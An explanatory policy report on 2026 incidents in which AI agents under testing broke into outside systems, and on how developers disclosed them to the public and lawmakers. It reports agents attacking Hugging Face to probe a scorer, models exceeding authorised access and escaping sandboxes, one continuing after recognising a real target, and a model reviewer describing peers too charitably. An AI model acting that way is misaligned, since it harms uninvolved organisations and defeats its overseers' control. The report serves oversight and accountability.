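OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' private reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

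The dates in scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Several important matters fell outside the investigation:

- the agents' use of message boards during training since May;
- their takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were any good.

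The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did in one week but almost none of how OpenAI behaved. MeriTalk noted in its coverage of a Senate inquiry that the investigators did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' conduct. The account of that timing comes from OpenAI's own report, which METR and Redwood did not see before publication and were not asked to verify.

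The investigators improved on the evidence they first received. For the first visit, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed agents that did something else of interest. In their drafts, METR and Redwood noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back. By the third visit they also had 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. To test how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, many transcripts had parts missing, so the set captured only a little over 90% of what agents did there. The check was not wholly independent, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts,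 but it would have exposed a careless or selective choice of transcripts.

Two other limits are harder to fix. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them. They caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also wrote that it depends on good relations with developers and had kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. It said this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, although it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report.

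Outside access still changed the public explanation of the attack. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already had the answers but thought the scorer might reject them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also described agents that kept attacking after they had found the correct answer, though it still listed looking up solutions online as a main reason for the attack.

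The Decoder reports that METR wants more thorough investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and sees narrower first investigations as a way to get basic facts out sooner. The work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

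Anthropic started searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. It stopped all such tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that Claude models had been doing hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, had left it connected to the internet, and Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

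Anthropic contacted all three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the break-in, though the earliest incidents dated from April. Those organisations might never have found out if Anthropic had not reviewed 141,006 test runs.

The post is fairly detailed and includes facts that reflect badly on Anthropic. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic also distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's, calling its own closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. Outsiders had little evidence to check this account against at the time. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript within a week and said it was discussing a review with METR.

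In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set of tests with internet access that the July search had not covered. The tests included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for METR's review had therefore already led to a disclosure. Anthropic said it had relied on an automated search in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on the much larger search that followed.

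Meta disclosed far less. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with breaking the story. Reuters reported Meta's confirmation on 5 August in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), reporting for NPR in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its statement "very brief" and vague. Meta told the BBC that it was investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts, according to Ticong (2026) in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

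Google was the last of the four. Willison (2026) linked to a news report that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, which Google confirmed in September. Google may have found the break-ins earlier and told the three companies privately. But the public learned about them from the press, two months after OpenAI's statement and after Anthropic had publicly urged other developers to check their records.

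Irregular also ran the tests in the Meta and Google incidents. In a post-mortem covered by CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, it said it had unintentionally given models access to the internet. The Record quoted a critic who objected that the post described the events as a single incident in one place and as "many different incidents" in another. The distinction affects incident counts, because one faulty environment led several developers' models to break into different organisations. A testing company with several clients could notice such a pattern before any of them, but nothing in these cases suggests that Irregular told the public before its clients did.

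### How long each disclosure took

The table shows the number of days from the start of each event. Where only the month is known, the figure is the shortest possible gap. A dash marks a step with no firm date.

| Event | When it happened | Developer found it | Affected parties told | Made public | Days from event to publication | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
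| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI: four accounts on other services | From 9 July | By 20 July for at least one | — | 28 July | 19 | 8 |
| OpenAI: agents' message board | From 12 May | Late May, by one team | Internal to OpenAI | 5 August | 85 | About 70 |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not reached | 30 July | At least 91 | 6 |
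| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | By September | September | At least 213 | — |
| Meta: one company | — | — | — | 5 August | — | — |
| Google: three companies | May | — | — | September | At least 96 | — |

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed break-ins within about a week of recognising them. Most of the delay came earlier, before the companies knew that anything had happened. California's 15-day deadline, for the incidents it covers, also runs from discovery, so a developer that never searches its old test records may have nothing to report. Anthropic deserves credit for its review, which led to a disclosure that no victim or journalist was asking for.

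The message board is different, because staff had seen it in May and OpenAI did not make it public until August. OpenAI says this happened because the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or understand its significance. If so, some staff had the information for weeks while the people responsible for incidents did not.

OpenAI's ten-day gap is the shortest in the table, but Hugging Face had published after five days, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part secret for long. The gaps for Meta's incident can't be calculated. The table contains only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. Incidents that no one has noticed, or that a company has settled privately with a victim, would probably have longer gaps.

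### Models without a system card

These incidents involved models in testing, while developers publish system cards and transparency reports when they release a model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would never have had to publish either document for that model.

The public learned about that model because of the attack. OpenAI has disclosed that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that it was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that only a small number of staff used it. An unreleased model can also affect products that people use, for example if a developer uses it to produce training data for its next model. METR noted that investigating this possibility was outside its scope. One of Anthropic's three July incidents also involved an unreleased research model.

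A system card wouldn't have helped much even for the released models. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters used on the public version, and Anthropic tested Claude without its usual safeguards. Developers do this deliberately, to measure what a model can do at its most capable. OpenAI wrote that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, and Anthropic wrote that its own would have blocked the behaviour. Both claims are plausible, and they mean that a reader can't learn from the safeguards listed in a system card what was protecting other companies during the tests.

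Officials may know more, from the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to California.

### A proposal for disclosing internal deployment

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues at MATS Research, sets out what a developer could report about the models it uses itself. They note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal models a developer should disclose, or which of them should be public.

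Under their definition, a model is internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. This includes models that the public can also use, because otherwise the disclosures would miss many of the systems that do safety-critical work.

Under capabilities, a developer would explain how each internal model relates to its public ones, give scores on a few benchmarks for AI research and software engineering, and report what share of its internal computing goes to internal models. Outsiders could then spot a jump in ability before release. The main risk is commercial, because competitors could learn of a new training run months early and might speed up their own internal research if they saw computing power shift towards it. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators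 and auditors first and the public after a short delay, and replacing raw computing figures with normalised ones. They propose new benchmark scores after each major model update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. The scores may be the weakest of these disclosures, since they concede that the most capable models score close to the maximum on these tests.

Usage covers the kinds of task the models do, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This is the most useful category for judging how bad an accident could get, because a model that runs unattended for days can do more damage than one that stops after a few minutes. Disclosing it might reveal proprietary methods, and a company that admits to little human review could attract bad publicity or a regulator's attention. Charnock and colleagues think high-level summaries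 would solve most of the problem of revealing methods but only part of the problem of unwanted attention. Developers already publish some of this information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of that model's development.

For safety mitigations, a developer would list its monitoring and controls, say how it had tried to defeat them, and give its models' scores on misalignment tests. This would give outsiders some assurance that the safeguards exist and that someone has tested them. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads it, get around the safeguards.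 Their general solution is to publish an outline and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels.

The governance items include which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, which kinds of model behaviour it monitors, and how it plans to respond. Published rules would give outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and would be relevant to the concern that a few insiders could misuse a powerful system. But exact details of who has access or what triggers a response would probably also help someone planning to steal or misuse a model.

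Some of these disclosures would have been useful in July. Anyone who knew what OpenAI planned to do when agents misbehaved could have asked why a test continued after the 27 June alert. Information about model families would have put the 28 July sentence about upcoming releases in context. But a high-level summary can mislead just as that sentence could, so someone with access to the details would need to vouch for the public version.

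The definition also has a gap, because a model undergoing a test is not necessarily performing a privileged task. OpenAI's research model might qualify because some staff used it for research, but Anthropic's "internal research test model" might not. A developer could follow the whole proposal without disclosing anything about models that it only tests, and these incidents began in testing.

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a policy framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The requirement is close to Charnock and colleagues' usage category, but it would be legally binding. It would give federal officials a closer look at the practice while a federal task force under Jay Clayton works out the government's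 relationship with developers. If only federal officials received the information, the public would learn no more from it than from the confidential summaries that developers already send to California.

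## What lawmakers are told before and at hearings

Members of Congress began asking about the July break-ins with little more information than a newspaper reader had. On 31 July the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI, citing only the company's statement and press reports. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led a much longer letter on 10 August that also relied mainly on company posts and press reports. He and his colleagues twice asked OpenAI to describe events they knew of from Reuters.

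The White House may have learned more than lawmakers. Casar and his colleagues cited reports that OpenAI was about to show the administration its most powerful model. Lawmakers can request information in several ways, but most of these methods don't require the company to answer.

### The steps before a hearing

The least formal way to inform lawmakers is a private meeting, which has no official record. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia were due to see Senator Mark Warner in the last week of July.

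Members can ask a company to brief them or their staff, usually in private. Any member can send a letter with questions and a deadline, but the deadline has no legal force. For a formal inquiry, a committee invites written submissions, which it normally publishes. It may also hold a transcribed interview, in which members or staff question someone in private and keep a word-for-word record.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and anyone who ignores one risks prosecution or a lawsuit. Committees issue subpoenas through their chairs or by a vote, so the majority party controls their use. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* points out that minority members can't call a hearing or compel a witness to testify.

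Knowingly giving false information to a committee's investigation is a federal crime even when the witness hasn't taken an oath. It is less clear whether this law covers replies to members who write without a committee's authority.

| Step | Can lawmakers force it? | What the public usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | No | Nothing official |
| Briefing | No | The request, if members publish it |
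| Letter with a deadline | No | The letter, and the reply if either side publishes it |
| Written submission | Rarely | The submission, unless the committee keeps it confidential |
| Transcribed interview | Only by threatening a subpoena | A transcript, if the committee releases it |
| Subpoena | Yes | Often the subpoena itself, but the documents only if the committee releases them |
| Public hearing | Yes, with a subpoena | Video, written statements and testimony |
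| Questions for the record | Rarely | Written answers, sometimes weeks later |

Three Republican committee chairs went through several of these steps quickly in November 2026, when they investigated the smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips. On 4 November they asked the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a briefing. On 12 November, just after he resigned, they asked him to a closed, transcribed interview on 1 December. According to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026), which quotes the letters, he had until the following evening to accept "or a subpoena will be issued". One of the chairs, Brian Mast, told reporters the same day that Huang had agreed to testify. The Vanguard USA is a little-known site, but other reports confirm that the committees scheduled the interviews.

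The Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August could not make a threat like that.

### The letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, sent the letter. In the text posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, they asked for a briefing but listed no questions and set no deadline. They announced the request on 3 August, and a week later The Next Web counted it as the only formal request backed by a committee. Neither side appears to have published an account of what OpenAI told the lawmakers.

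On 10 August Casar's office released three letters. In one, House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to hold public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Johnson, a Republican, had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in June and called the meeting productive. Casar and Doris Matsui of California led the other two letters, one to OpenAI with 29 signatures and one to Anthropic with 22.

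Rep. Casar's office (2026) published the OpenAI letter in full. It contains 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and a request to release the logs of the incident, with a deadline of 24 August for both the answers and the logs. Some questions are about facts OpenAI probably already had, such as when it first contacted Hugging Face. Others require a search of its records, such as how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized boundary. Question 7 includes a request for a guarantee that nothing similar will happen again, which no developer could honestly give.

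In Question 22, the members reopened the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had justified leaving out certain safeguards by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The members asked what the company would do now that its models plainly had that autonomy.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late and five days after publishing its technical report. The public can read both replies because Rep. Casar's office posted them with his responses in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Otherwise, readers would have had to rely on press accounts.

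OpenAI told House Democrats in a letter that its engineers were developing automated shutdown for AI systems. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), it also promised to monitor the tools its systems use more closely and said it had made the internet harder to reach during safety tests. The shutdown plan was already public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted. OpenAI had explained in its own report that alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

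For much of the rest, OpenAI pointed to published material: its blog post and Black Hat talk, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog. Casar (2026) called this insufficient on 2 September and listed questions he considered still open. The table compares some of the August questions with his letter and press accounts of OpenAI's reply.

| What the members asked for | What they got |
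|---|---|
| A timeline of the attack (question 1) | References to published reports |
| Steps to prevent a repeat (question 7) | A description of new monitoring and shutdown work |
| The task prompt and scoring incentives (question 12) | Descriptions in published reports, but not the originals |
| How often models reached the internet without permission (question 4) | A footnote acknowledging activity in May and June, with no count |
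| How OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place (question 11) | No answer |
| How often an internal model exceeded its authority in the past year, and whom OpenAI told (question 13) | No answer |
| Details of tests in which monitoring had been disconnected (question 8) | No answer |
| Whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or any government agency (question 21) | No agency named |
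| The logs | Not released |

Casar was judging answers to his own questions, and a few of his complaints are weak. A public report is arguably a better answer than a private letter to 29 members. The raw logs might also expose credentials, Hugging Face's data or unfixed software flaws, although OpenAI could redact these details.

These reasons don't explain why OpenAI left questions 11 and 13 unanswered. The date on which it classified a model, or the number of times its models broke out, would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI does not seem to have told Casar why it skipped these questions. Skipping a question is easier in a letter than at a hearing, where a witness has to avoid it aloud and the next member can ask it again.

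In a parallel letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether the three break-ins it had disclosed were the only ones. The company disclosed a fourth that month. Anthropic's reply did disclose that its Mythos 5 model had worked out that uploading a malicious software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The company mentioned follow-up experiments but said little about the results.

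Casar also used each company's disclosures to question the other. OpenAI had admitted that one of its teams saw warning signs in May, so he asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anything before 23 July. He also asked Anthropic to commit to a report as detailed as OpenAI's and give a date for it. He gave both companies until 15 September.

### The Senate's questions and the September hearing

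Two senators wrote to OpenAI separately on 9 September. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked seven questions and requested answers by 24 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). His letter concerns evidence that emerged after OpenAI's report. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and suggested that the company had known by June. Blumenthal asked when it knew, why it hadn't disclosed this, and whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information.

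OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that makes recommendations on critical safety decisions. Blumenthal also asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Outsiders rarely learn either of these things, and no law discussed earlier requires OpenAI to publish them.

Josh Hawley, a Republican, was in a stronger position because he chairs a Senate subcommittee and his party had the majority. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had opened an investigation and asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions and provide a wide range of documents by 1 October. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had kept testing after it detected rogue behaviour, and complained that its report had "redacted many important details". No reply from OpenAI to Hawley, or to Casar's second letter, seems to have become public.

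Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due, so the senators could not count on having them when they questioned witnesses. A year earlier, Hawley had demanded documents about chatbots and children from AI companies after a hearing rather than before it, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

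The 2026 hearing focused more on remedies than on what had happened in July. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents now do too much work too quickly for people to supervise them closely, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He urged companies and the federal government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what incidents have occurred. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported his call for more disclosure of incidents.

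MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes Hawley's preferred approach, a planned bill that would make companies liable for damage caused by agents they designed recklessly, and users liable for deploying agents recklessly. The bill would affect disclosure indirectly, since lawsuits force companies to produce documents. The senators did not agree on next steps.

### What has followed in Washington

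On 15 September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to take up AI legislation at once. They argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House was about to recess until after the November elections, and Speaker Johnson sent members home a day early.

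House Democrats Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee later asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI for a complete list of their models' attempts to get into outside systems, due by 2 October (Cumhuriyet, *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*). Their request was a broader form of Casar's unanswered question 13 and covered companies he had not written to. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

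The known compulsory demands for information came from outside Congress. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC can get answers that Casar could not, but it normally keeps them confidential. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). The lawsuit is likely to make more documents public than the FTC's investigation, though it could take years.

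### The Medicare breach and the Australian hearing

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that on 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI discovered the access in August, while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a publicly available address. In late September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had breached several government websites and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

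The email came 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out. The public heard at least 13 days after the email. OpenAI could have published the news in that time, but so could the government if it had read the email and checked the claim.

Two of Casar's August questions turned out to bear on the Medicare access. Question 13 asked how many times a model had entered a system without permission, and question 21 asked about OpenAI's rules for telling affected parties, including foreign governments. OpenAI had already discovered the access when it replied on 31 August, but its reply gave members no count and no hint that such a case existed. It may still have been checking the facts. It told Australia ten days later.

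OpenAI published an apology in a blog post the week before the hearing. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testified in Sydney before the Australian Parliament's joint select committee on AI and apologised again. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon gave reporters a short statement but took no questions, so the committee was the first to question him in public that day.

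Before the hearing, the public already knew:

- when the model had reached the Medicare data, and how late OpenAI had told the government;
- that its agents had also got into other Australian government sites;
- that OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

Press reports of the hearing, including one in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, add these points:

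- Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone affected.
- He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.
- He said the review went back to November 2025 and had found no other Australian cases.
- He put the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to improving alignment at a "low double-digit percentage", a substantial increase.
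- He promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and then send regular updates.

Kwon's explanation for the delay and his agreement that nobody else might have noticed are the most credible of these statements, because neither helps the company. Outsiders can't check the rest. "Substantially increased" means little without the earlier figure, and OpenAI is the only source for the claim that there are no other Australian cases.

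Kwon and Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, both said their companies would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which the government is considering. Orr said Anthropic had looked for similar cases in Australia and found none, and that it would have notified the government "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it had. Anthropic acted about that fast in July once it knew of its own break-ins, though the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

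Both companies had also sent the committee written submissions asking for changes to copyright law to encourage AI training in Australia. Rights holders oppose these changes. The submissions reflected the companies' own priorities, and the committee had to ask about the breach in person.

### Companies that decline to attend

A hearing can bring out facts only if the company attends. In 2025 Google and OpenAI declined to appear before a British parliamentary committee. British select committees can formally summon witnesses, but Parliament has rarely punished anyone for ignoring a summons and cannot in practice compel an executive who lives abroad to attend. Australian committees have the same difficulty with foreign witnesses, so Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could decline to appear before them without legal consequences.

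By October 2026 the companies had become more willing to appear before committees. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered questions from the House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Committees had gained no new powers in the meantime, so the companies probably attended because, after a summer of break-ins, refusing would have looked worse than giving awkward answers.

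At the session, Tom Duff Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in Europe, told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment. He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. His account is one of the few public explanations of why a developer decided against releasing a model.

### Open and closed sessions

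In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators, with technology executives among the guests. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg (2026) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argue that this was a serious mistake because neither the press nor the public could assess what the guests said, and the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They had asked Schumer at the time to publish the briefing materials and open future meetings.

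Hickok and Rotenberg also blame the closed forums for the resulting report, which emphasised funding for AI and had little on safeguards, and for the failure of bipartisan bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data. They argue that without public hearings, few people understood the proposals or why they mattered.

This is the weakest part of their case. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and bills fail for many reasons. Hawley's open hearing in September 2026 also ended without agreement. Their point about unchecked claims is stronger and does not depend on what happened to the bills. If a company gives senators an optimistic account in private, nobody with contrary evidence will know there is anything to correct.

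The best argument for closed sessions is that some information would do damage if made public. In question 16 of the August letter, Casar's group asked how many unknown software flaws OpenAI's models had discovered, whether anyone had fixed them, and whether other users were still exposed. A full public answer could have helped attackers find them. A committee that insists on open sessions must either do without the answer or wait until the flaws are fixed.

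Private sessions can also improve public ones, because members who already know the facts are harder to put off with evasive answers. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted answers from the FBI before Congress brought in Huang. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that its regular intelligence briefings put it in a unique position to question Huang about chips that had reached China. A company may also speak sooner in private, when its findings are incomplete and a public mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Kwon's explanation for the delay in Australia suggests that such caution is real, though OpenAI could have told the government confidentially in August and didn't.

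These reasons justify a closed session before or alongside a public one, but not a closed session with no published record afterwards. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took this position on Huang, saying that a transcribed interview was critical but "should not replace a public hearing" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senator Andy Kim asked for both a classified briefing and sworn testimony. The 2023 forums are hard to defend by this standard, because much of the discussion was about general policy and Schumer could have published a summary without exposing anyone's secrets.

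Hickok and Rotenberg cite the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings even though it was investigating terrorism. The commission also interviewed far more people in private than it heard in public. It is a good model for AI oversight partly because it did both and then published a detailed report.

### When control of Congress changes

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control on 3 January 2027. They will then choose committee chairs, schedule hearings and hold the subpoena power. Members who could only write letters in August will belong to the majority, and some may lead committees. Ramirez, who signed both the subcommittee's briefing request and Casar's letters, is seeking to chair the oversight subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee. If she succeeds, she could ask OpenAI the same questions again and follow up with a subpoena if necessary.

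Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his successor may not continue his investigation. Bills that have not passed will lapse, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a dangerous model shut down. Subpoenas will also have limits, because the Justice Department, which answers to President Trump, decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress. A committee can go to court itself, but that is slow. Most companies negotiate long before then, and they usually compromise on a closed interview or a partial set of documents.

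OpenAI and Anthropic will also have to compete for attention. Most of the plans Hendrix and Jackson list for late November concern US controls on chip exports and Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated that month after pressure from Trump. Hickok and Rotenberg want the next majority leader to commit to a series of public AI hearings early in the new Congress, with workers, teachers, parents and independent scientists among the witnesses.

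## What oversight bodies publish about their own work

Lawmakers who can't get an answer from a company can look at what other oversight bodies have published about its models. The table compares what seven of those bodies publish.

| Body | Publishes about named models or companies | Keeps back | Who decides the wording | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test results, mostly on cyber skills and misbehaviour | Most biological and chemical results for named models | The institute; developers' rights are not public | From one week to several weeks after release |
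| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Detailed evaluations until June 2026, one since | Its tests since then | Administration officials can stop publication | Unpredictable |
| EU AI Office | List of models with systemic risk | Developers' technical files, reports and replies | The European Commission | No findings on a named model so far, it seems |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The office, within limits set by statute | Yearly from 2027, without names |
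| US Federal Trade Commission | Complaints and settlements | Documents it collects while investigating | The commission; companies negotiate settlements | Often years |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Very little of its own | Its advice on particular releases | OpenAI | When the company chooses |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Very little of its own | Its deliberations | Anthropic and the trustees | When the company chooses |

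### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. Between spring and October 2026 it published six blog posts whose title or summary named the models discussed. These covered Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (in one post), Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. All six were about the models' hacking skills or misbehaviour during hacking tests.

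AISI's posts on biology are mostly about methods. In October it tested whether "leading coding agents" could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, but its summary didn't name the agents. Caution is reasonable, because a ranking of models by how much they help with a pathogen could help someone choose which model to misuse. But the public then has to rely on developers for judgments such as Anthropic's decision that its 5.1 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

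AISI doesn't write a post about every model it tests. It published cyber scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 only as comparisons in its post about GPT-5.5. It also publishes pooled results, as in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, which drew on two years of evaluations. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body of how quickly frontier AI is advancing. This is a judgment of her own institute's work, though few other governments publish anything comparable.

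Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer can review or veto what AISI writes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give evaluators non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. AISI has published results that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic, so those companies probably have no general veto. If a company had used a narrower veto to remove a paragraph, outsiders would not know.

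### Three UK evaluations from 2026

AISI tests models' hacking skills with 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with a chain of weaknesses for the model to exploit. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, becoming the second model to do so.

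By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models well ahead of their earlier ones. The order of the top two means little, because the 2.8-point gap between them probably amounts to about one expert task.

The scores also don't measure how safe a company's own network is. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI explained that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Performance was also still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better than the scores indicate.

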